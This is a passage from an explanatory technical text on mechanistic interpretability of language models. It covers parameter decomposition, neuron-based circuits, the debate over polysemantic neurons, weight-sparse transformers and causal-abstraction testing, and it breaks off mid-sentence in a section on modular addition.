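In one example, the model reads "The princess lost" and gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To keep only the pieces relevant to this prediction, the researchers trained new importance values for this prompt alone, once with adversarial and random masks and once without them. They kept 150 pieces with the masks and six without them, then measured the probability of "her" using each set of pieces.

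| Treatment of the pieces outside the graph | 150-piece graph | Six-piece graph |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Masked at random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Masked adversarially | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The small graph is easy to understand because it has two paths with distinct roles. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other detects a verb at "lost" and promotes pronouns. Removing the first path's attention output piece from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The six pieces still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

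This graph would score well on an ordinary faithfulness test, since its six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. But the adversarial test shows that they don't suppress other computations that would lead to different words. The 150-piece graph is more complete, though the researchers traced only its two strongest paths. Its probability for "her" also fell below the original 0.586 under adversarial masks, so it is still incomplete.

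A second example supports the adversarial standard more directly. Given "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. In the original model, removing the graph's output pieces in the second attention layer lowers this to 0.015. In a version that contains only the graph's pieces, removing the same ones leaves the probability close to 1, wrongly suggesting that they don't matter. With adversarial masks, removing them lowers it to 0.021, close to the original model's result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work on finding circuits, since most methods test their circuits without an adversary.

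### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece corresponds to one step in the computation, changing that piece should change only that step. The researchers tested this with emoticons. They found several pieces in the third MLP layer's output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They edited one so that the model would predict "o" next, making a surprised face.

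The piece has the form uvᵀ, and the edit replaces it with

−α û_o vᵀ

where û_o is a unit vector along the unembedding direction for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this piece's reading, v · x, happens to be negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edited piece adds 6 units along the direction for "o". On other text, where the reading is close to zero, it adds almost nothing.

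The edit made "o" more likely in the intended places. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank change to the weights, and measured side effects on the tokens around each emoticon and on general text. LoRA trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on both. With ten examples, its side effects were smaller on nearby tokens but larger on general text. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them. The experiment shows that an analyst can use a piece to make a predictable change without training, but it doesn't yet show that this is the best way to edit a model.

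### Whether superposition splits this way

When many circuits share a matrix, splitting it may require more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. In the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a critic argued that the size of a matrix limits how many pieces the method can find in it. A co-author replied that the method can find more, but conceded that none of the paper's toy models shows this directly.

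Suppose three ReLU neurons each read one of the feature directions in the earlier triangle of three features in a plane. Their input matrix has rank 2, but it splits into three pieces, one per neuron. When only feature A is active, the neurons for B and C each receive −0.5, so they output zero. Weakening or removing the pieces for B and C leaves those outputs at zero, so only A's piece is important.

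Without the ReLU, this no longer works. For example, a layer that copies the plane has the identity as its matrix, which we can write as ⅔ of the sum of wwᵀ over the three feature directions w. When only A is active, B's piece still contributes −⅓ of B's direction to the output, so removing it causes an error. All three pieces are therefore important on every input, and nothing in the method favors them over two orthogonal pieces.

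The critic worried that an MLP layer's output matrix is in the second situation, because it writes directly to the residual stream. The author replied that networks probably don't build this matrix from separate outputs for each circuit, since the result would be very noisy. The author also argued that if a layer applies one linear operation to all features, it shouldn't be split by feature anyway. This is consistent with the reasons for starting from the weights, but an analyst who wants to know which features pass through such a layer will still need another method.

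In the language model's second attention layer, each of the four matrices had between 15 and 226 pieces in use, far fewer than its 768 dimensions. This doesn't settle the dispute, because either the matrices contain no more mechanisms than that, or they contain more and VPD failed to separate them.

### Cost, tuning and incomplete mechanisms

A model with 67 million parameters is still very small. To decompose it, VPD uses an importance function that is itself an eight-layer transformer, which reads the inputs to all 24 matrices. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the decomposed weights. Restricting the decomposition to one kind of text might reduce the compute needed, but the researchers haven't tested this.

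Results also depend on the loss weights, though VPD, unlike APD, doesn't require choosing k. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the importance term as one of the most sensitive. If its weight is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the output poorly, and if it is too low, too many pieces are important at once. A low weight on the frequency term produces fewer pieces, which have several unrelated meanings. Even in finished decompositions, some pieces had one role when their reading was positive and another when it was negative, so an analyst should check examples of both signs before naming a piece.

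Rank-one pieces are also only parts of mechanisms, since a mechanism may involve several matrices. To group them, the researchers minimise the cost

the sum, over groups i, of sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, k is the number of groups, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in the group. The result depends heavily on α. For two equally common pieces among 10,000 groups, α = 1 favours merging them if each is important on more than about 13% of the tokens where the other is. With α = 10, the threshold is about 60%. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analysis. The method also only considers pieces that are important at the same token, so it could miss the connection between an induction head's queries and keys.

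A graph of these pieces is also not yet an algorithm, because its edges show how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt but can't be used to compute the model's output. Pieces of an MLP layer's input matrix still combine inside its neurons, where the effect of one piece can depend on the others. The researchers roughly estimated how often two pieces act strongly on the same neurons at once. The estimate suggested that these interactions may be simpler than the number of neurons would allow, but the researchers have yet to describe how the neurons combine the pieces.

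## Using neurons as units, and training models that are easier to split

MLP neurons can also serve as units. They are already part of the model, so an analyst doesn't have to train a dictionary or explain reconstruction error. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, but in work published in 2026, they proved easier to use than expected. Other researchers have instead trained transformers whose parts are easier to separate.

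### The two poles of a gated neuron

In a gated MLP layer, each neuron reads the residual stream x along a gate direction g and a second direction u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative z. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the stream.

| g · x | u · x | SiLU(g · x) | Activation |
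|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

The neuron can therefore write strongly in two opposite directions, w and −w, and different text may trigger each. Researchers call the positive and negative activations the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a late-layer neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about the password cracker John the Ripper. It does so only through its negative pole. The neuron has one function if judged by what it writes, although the text that activates it makes it look polysemantic. An existing automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

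### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features as the nodes of a circuit. They point out that earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. Those are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning, and each mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

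The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The researchers scored every node on 300 such pairs, kept the k highest-scoring nodes, and replaced all the others with their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference between the two verbs' logits and m(nothing) is its value with every node ablated. They also applied the formula to everything outside the circuit, and called the result completeness, though Wang and colleagues had used that word for a different test. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

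With scores from integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features. A different scoring method, RelP, closed the gap. It runs the model as usual but simplifies the backward pass by treating the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of each SiLU as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever two values are multiplied. Suppose a neuron multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12. Each input's value times its gradient is 12, which would give a total credit of 24, and halving restores the correct total. A node's score is then

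(its activation on the original prompt − its activation on the changed prompt) × (the simplified gradient of m)

This takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in the same experiments. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four versions of the task. The tests ran on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the simplified gradients being accurate. But the scores are computed with attention held fixed, so, like attribution graphs, they can miss neurons whose effect comes from changing where a head attends.

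The links were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to exceed 80% faithfulness. Nobody could read a diagram with that many arrows, even though a list of 200 neurons may fit on a page.

They then repeated the Dallas example from the work on attribution graphs, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, the method selected 257 neurons on the prompt. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the top prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

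This shows that some neurons in the circuit fit the two-step explanation, but not that the explanation covers the other 234. Choosing a separate factor for each group also makes a positive result more likely. A test on a single "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it used the same range of factors on all 50 questions in the dataset. Varying this neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them.

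### The argument that networks are already clean

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, makes the much broader claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. It argues that the field misread the cat-and-car neuron and the car feature spread over dog neurons, two examples from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote.

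The best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image classifier behind both examples. In the original model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a version retrained with later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% were. This shouldn't have happened if the original layer mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, since the retrained model was no larger.

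Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to pack unrelated things together, the smallest versions should instead have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

On this account, most neurons that look polysemantic result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron repeatedly extends during training to cases related to the ones it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated. Superposition would instead group things because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

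Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The V-shape label is better than one that only fits the old examples, because it predicts new ones. A 30 October revision, described in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

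Cammarata says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car feature. The network would be using superposition there only if later layers read that combination. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons as interpretable.

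The 1.7% and 70% figures describe the same model but measure different things. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), one model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and another used it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron counted toward the 1.7% only if its explanation scored above a threshold. The 70% is the share of neurons judged, with much better tools, to have one main meaning. A neuron with a clear meaning could count toward the 70% but not the 1.7% if the exact strength of its activations is hard to predict.

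The 1.7% and 90% figures also come from different models and are percentages of different units, neurons and poles respectively. If 90% of poles have one job, and whether one pole does is independent of the other, then both poles have one job each in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one per pole. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, thezvi also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but considers the work an important contribution.

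With a sample of 500, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way. The result depends much more on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and describes how the count changes with weaker activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge might count as separate jobs. It may also activate where the next word is "boat", a connection that a tool that uses only the preceding text would miss. In small samples, counting only strong activations raised the share that were not arbitrary mixtures to about 97%.

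Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Looking at more examples would not easily settle the objection, because a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two things. A useful control would be to mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and see how often the same judges find a single meaning in the mixture.

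### Testing the descriptions

A prediction test avoids some of this argument, since a description that is too vague should predict badly. The technical paper that the essay promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP networks, called experts.

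They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description of a neuron's strong activations covers most of what it contributes.

Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons it affected. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The researchers also found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

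Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used it to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used it to simulate the neuron token by token. Where activations were strong, substituting these simulated values for the neuron recovered 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
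- Agents used it to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because even a rough description such as "places in the western United States" would exclude most random text. The second is much closer to what an algorithm-level model needs, because it uses the description's predictions inside the network. In that test, the description leaves about a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained, even where the neuron is easiest to describe.

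In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write to the residual stream, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

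The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and by only 40% in Granite.

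The 92.2% figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token, which the Goodfire experiment left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included this shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% when all the neurons were ranked together. Explaining one token in a large model could therefore require tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, even with a perfect description of each. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, as the agreement task shows, but the description of the whole network gets longer as models grow.

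### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

Even if every neuron in a model detected exactly one feature, the residual stream could still be in superposition, because the neurons far outnumber its dimensions and their write directions have to overlap. In the earlier triangle example, three neurons could each detect one feature perfectly and write along one of the three directions. Inspecting each neuron separately would reveal no problem, but with A and B both active at strength 1, a later component reading along A's direction would receive 0.5 instead of 1.

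The essay and the audits are about how many features share a neuron, so their findings are not evidence against interference in the residual stream, which depends on how many features share a dimension. Nearly everything in a transformer, including every attention head, has to read from the stream.

Clean neurons are evidence against some forms of computation in superposition. In the network trained with the fourth-power loss, each neuron responded strongly to 10 to 12 unrelated inputs, and only the combination of active neurons identified the input. If the audits' findings about strong activations are correct, language models don't do most of their computation this way. They might still do some computation this way through weak activations, which the audits largely left out and which together have a small effect on the loss.

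Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write to the stream instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes links between distant layers easier to interpret, but a direction with a stable meaning can still overlap with thousands of others.

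Deleting a feature's direction from a residual stream in superposition also damages overlapping features. With a neuron, an analyst can subtract only what it wrote, because its activation and write vector are both known exactly. Later neurons may still have been reading part of that vector as interference, so the effects of the ablation can include links the network never relied on.

The links are still the difficult part, because some of the virtual weights between neurons are interference. Naming both neurons may make a link look sensible or absurd, but it doesn't show whether removing the link would matter. This may be one reason Arora and colleagues needed so few neurons but so many links.

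A list of what each neuron does can also miss what neurons do together, so an algorithm-level model has to describe combinations of neurons as well as individual ones. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that it will be hard to be sure we know everything a neuron does, because a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when another neuron is active with it.

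### Training a transformer with few weights

One way to deal with too many links is to train a model that has few. OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

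In an ordinary transformer, a feature can lie along any direction in the stream, because rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the output. If a weight-sparse transformer keeps only one in a thousand of the weights from a 2,048-dimensional stream to its neurons, each neuron has about two inputs on average. Reading a feature spread over 100 coordinates takes 100 nonzero weights, instead of the one needed for a feature aligned with a single coordinate. Training therefore favours features that line up with single coordinates, and an analyst can use those coordinates as nodes.

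The researchers trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that kept the loss below a fixed target when they replaced every other node's activation with its average. At the same pretraining loss, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers.

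One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 links. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the output. Each of these steps corresponds to a few individual weights, so the algorithm can be read almost directly from the circuit.

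In another task, the model has to close a nested list with the right number of brackets. The circuit detects opening brackets, and a head averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate the depth. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore suspected that the model would underestimate the depth of long lists, and it did make mistakes on them. A description that predicts failures on new inputs is better supported than one that only reproduces correct answers.

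For a fixed number of parameters, a sparser model is less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, but the researchers had trouble scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute than an ordinary one of similar capability, partly because current hardware is designed for dense matrices.

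### Dividing the stream into channels

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) restricts which parts of the stream a component can write to, rather than restricting individual connections as sparse weights do. The residual stream becomes the sum of two vectors, one that only attention layers update and one that only MLP layers update. An analyst can then tell which type of component wrote any piece of information without tracing it back.

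The design can also reserve a separate channel for each attention head. In an ordinary transformer with 12 heads per layer, any head can pass information to any head in a later layer, so there are 144 possible direct links between two layers. If each head can read and write only its own channel, only 12 of those links remain. An intermediate version lets channels mix, but only by multiplying a whole channel by one number and adding the result to another channel. If each channel has 64 dimensions, that single number replaces a 64-by-64 matrix of 4,096 numbers, which makes the link's strength easy to read.

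In models with 29 million parameters, fully separate channels raised the loss by 8% over an ordinary design, while the intermediate version raised it by 2.5%. This is a far smaller penalty than for sparse weights, but the benefit is also smaller. The channels show where information came from and where it can go, but they don't prevent superposition inside a channel. With only 64 dimensions each, the channels may be more crowded than the original stream. An analyst would still need neurons, features or subspaces to describe what a channel contains.

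### What such a circuit shows about ordinary models

A circuit in a weight-sparse model shows that a transformer can learn a certain algorithm for a task, but an ordinary model may have learned a different one. The sparsity constraint favours algorithms that need few connections, while an ordinary model can spread a computation over many components and keep backups. One head does the copying in the quotation-mark circuit, whereas in GPT-2 small several name mover heads did the same job, and other heads took over when researchers ablated them.

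Gao and colleagues tried to connect a weight-sparse model to an ordinary, already trained model by training the sparse model together with bridges between the two. At each layer, one small network translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. The training aims to let a run start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with the same output. The researchers can then change a readable node in the sparse model, such as the one for the type of quotation mark, translate the change, and check whether the ordinary model's output changes as expected. In early results on a few tasks, the output changed at least partly as expected.

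But a bridge can be wrong in the same way as a transcoder. If the sparse model computes the right activations by a different method, the translation will still match on ordinary text. When changing one node has the expected effect on the ordinary model, this shows that the model uses similar information at that layer, but not that it obtained the information in the same way. To support the whole algorithm, an analyst would have to change each intermediate variable and check that the later variables in the ordinary model respond as they do in the sparse one.

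Even without a bridge, a sparse circuit gives an analyst a specific hypothesis to test in an ordinary model. The quotation-mark circuit suggests that an ordinary model might store the type of mark as a single signed quantity near the opening mark and copy it forward by attention. Activation patching between prompts that differ only in that mark would show whether the information takes this path. The test suggested by the bracket circuit is even simpler and doesn't require access to the weights. An analyst can lengthen the list and check whether the ordinary model also underestimates its depth. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't relying on the same average.

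## Turning a circuit into a stated algorithm and testing it

To turn a circuit with many units into an algorithm with a few variables, an analyst groups the units that jointly do one job, names the quantity each group passes on, and writes down how each quantity depends on earlier ones. The analyst can then test the algorithm by changing one of these quantities inside the network and checking whether the effect matches the algorithm's prediction.

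### From 23 links to one variable

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) turned a circuit into a stated algorithm and tested it. They studied in-context learning, in which a model adapts to patterns in its input without changing its weights. Their transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. They trained it to predict the next symbol in sequences that each came from one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the next of ten symbols depends only on the current one.

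It could do this in four ways:

| Evidence taken from the sequence | Without knowing the training chains | By recognising a training chain |
|---|---|---|
| How often each symbol occurs | Predict the frequent symbols | Identify the chain from these frequencies, then recall its probabilities |
| Which symbol follows which | Predict what has followed the current symbol so far | Identify the chain from these pairs, then recall its probabilities |

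Gibson and colleagues wrote down the ideal predictor for each strategy and compared it with the network. The network's predictions were close to one of these four predictors at almost every stage of training and for almost every K. The network first learned to predict frequent symbols, then memorised the chains if there were few of them, or switched abruptly to counting pairs if there were more than about 94.

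This evidence covered only outputs. To examine the network's internals, the researchers split it into 23 links, replaced the signal on one link at a time with its average, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the links whose effect exceeded a threshold, then added and removed single links to test whether the circuit was sufficient and whether it needed every part.

In the circuit that memorises chains from pairs, the first attention head brings in the previous symbol, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector. The second head averages these vectors over the sequence. The second MLP combines the average with information about the current symbol to make the prediction. In symbols:

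φ = (1/n) × (the sum, over positions i, of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ))

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Here λ stands for the first layer, φ for the average and ψ for the second MLP. The circuit's only new variable is φ, which identifies the chain. λ has to be nonlinear, because if it were a function of the previous symbol plus a function of the current symbol, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs.

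If the description is right, replacing φ in a sequence from chain A with φ from a sequence from chain B should make the network apply B's probabilities to the current symbol, and it did. A smaller model trained with only the three operations also reproduced the memorising behaviour.

With 64 or 128 chains, swapping φ still worked, but the few links in the circuit no longer reproduced the predictions well, and adding more links helped only gradually. So φ seems to be the right variable, but the list of steps around it is incomplete. This was also a favourable case, since the researchers knew how the data was generated and could write down every ideal predictor in advance.

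### Causal abstraction, with three numbers

Replacing φ is a form of activation patching, which researchers call an interchange intervention when the aim is to test an algorithm. They run the network on one input, the base, but give φ the value it has on another input, the source. They can make the same swap in the algorithm by giving the corresponding variable its value from the source. If the network and the algorithm produce the same output for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

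Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then S + z. The hypothesis is that S is at a place L in the network. Write A(b; S ← s) for the algorithm's output on base b when S takes its value from source s, and N(b; L ← s) for the network's output when L does. The claim is that

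N(b; L ← s) = A(b; S ← s)

for every b and s. A full test also swaps the place that holds z, and both places together.

With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), S changes from 3 to 9, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also returns 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. But the network would also return 12 if L held y + z, because 1 + 11 = 12, and a different source can distinguish the two hypotheses.

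| Source, with base (1, 2, 3) | If L holds x + y | If L holds y + z | If L holds only x | If L has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Real networks seldom agree with an algorithm on every swap. The usual measure is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (the number of swaps on which the outputs agree) / (the number of swaps tested)

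When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing inside the network, and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. With different inputs, IIA and accuracy can differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small network that is right on all four of its possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two variables, which makes 32 possible swaps, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so its IIA is 81.25%. Adding training on a swap raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's behaviour.

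A high IIA can also be misleading. If a variable is either true or false, about half of all random swaps may leave it unchanged, and a location with no effect on the output will agree with the algorithm on those swaps. Reporting the score separately for swaps that should change the answer is safer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate, so the choice of swaps is up to the analyst.

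### Searching for the place

In the example, we assumed that we knew where to look. In a transformer, a variable may lie along directions that match no neuron or head. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace from the swaps themselves:

1. Write the algorithm, and choose a variable, a layer and a number of dimensions k.
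2. Start with a random k-dimensional subspace of that layer's activations.
3. For many pairs of inputs, replace the part of the base activation inside the subspace with the same part of the source activation, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm returns after the same swap, and adjust the subspace by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights stay fixed.
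5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

If the columns of Q are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the swap in step 3 is

h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Under superposition, such a swap can also change the readings of other features. In the earlier triangle of features, suppose that only B is active in the base and only A in the source, both at strength 1. Swapping along A's direction gives a vector on which A reads 1 and B reads 0.25. If both features were active at strength 1, each would read 0.5. The swap's combination of readings may never occur in the network's normal operation, so the test might fail for that reason even if the algorithm is right.

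DAS can also succeed for the wrong reason, because it searches for whatever makes the swaps work. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which similar methods scored above chance even on networks with random weights. DAS therefore needs two controls, one that runs the same search on an untrained copy of the network and one that searches for the variable of a rival algorithm.

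### A quantity the network contains but doesn't pass on

It might seem easier to train a probe for each variable and skip the swaps. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how badly this can go wrong. They trained ten-layer transformers on prompts with a number N, a base B and a digit position D. The network had to return the digit at position D when N is written in base B:

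digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at positions 0 and 1, and 0 at position 2. Three networks, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.83% accuracy on prompts with held-out combinations of N and B.

The formula suggests an algorithm that raises B to the power D, divides N by the result, rounds down, and takes the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for each of these quantities at every token and layer. For each quantity, the table gives the best probe's R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. The last column gives the R² of a linear prediction made directly from N, B and D.

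| Quantity | Best place | R² from activations | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / Bᴰ, rounded down | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The digit | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The intermediate quantities appear in the order in which the formula needs them. However, probes could also read them fairly well from networks with random weights, which was a warning against announcing the algorithm at this point, as many analysts would have done. For the two quotients at the token for D, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the random-weight result and a perfect readout.

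If the network follows the formula, the output positions should read the quotient from the token for D. They can do this only through attention, so Darade and Thorat first blocked that attention. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 cut accuracy to 35.06%. The outputs therefore depended mainly on what they read in the early layers, though later layers also contributed.

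The researchers then tested what this route carries. They took the keys and values that the output positions read from the token for D, replaced them with those from another prompt (the donor), and left the rest of the run unchanged. Suppose the prompt asks for position 1 of 255 in base 16, where the quotient is 15. A donor with N = 100 has a quotient of 6, so if the route carries the quotient, the swap should change the answer from 15 to 6.

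| Donor differs only in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The outputs responded only to the donor's digit position. The quotient was present at that token, but the output positions did not use it from there. Replacing only the layer 1 keys and values produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time, so the information about D travels through several layers.

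A search for a sparse circuit gave a consistent result. The circuit kept about 28% of the possible connections between token positions and still answered 93.40% of prompts correctly. In it, N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate paths and combine only there. Of the 18 connections found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

Darade and Thorat suggest that a quotient the network contains but doesn't pass on could be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so weights that help the output positions combine N, B and D may produce similar quantities at other tokens.

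They didn't work out how the output positions compute the digit, and the network may well calculate a quotient there. They show only that the route from D to the output doesn't carry it. In general, a quantity can be decodable without being used. A probe can suggest a variable and a place for it, but showing that a later step reads the variable there requires a swap along the route from that place to the later step.

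### Competing accounts of arithmetic

Researchers have proposed several algorithms for how networks add, and it isn't always obvious whether they disagree. The best-understood case is modular addition in small networks, where numbers wrap around like days of the week. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a one-layer transformer that adds by rotation. For addition modulo 7, such a network places the number a at the angle 2πka/7 on a circle, where k is a whole number. It combines the two angles by multiplication and gives each candidate answer c the score

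cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

This is largest when c is the correct answer.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that some networks use a different method. Instead of multiplying, a "pizza" network averages the two points. The midpoint still indicates the sum, but it lies closer to the centre of the circle the further apart the two numbers are. The score becomes

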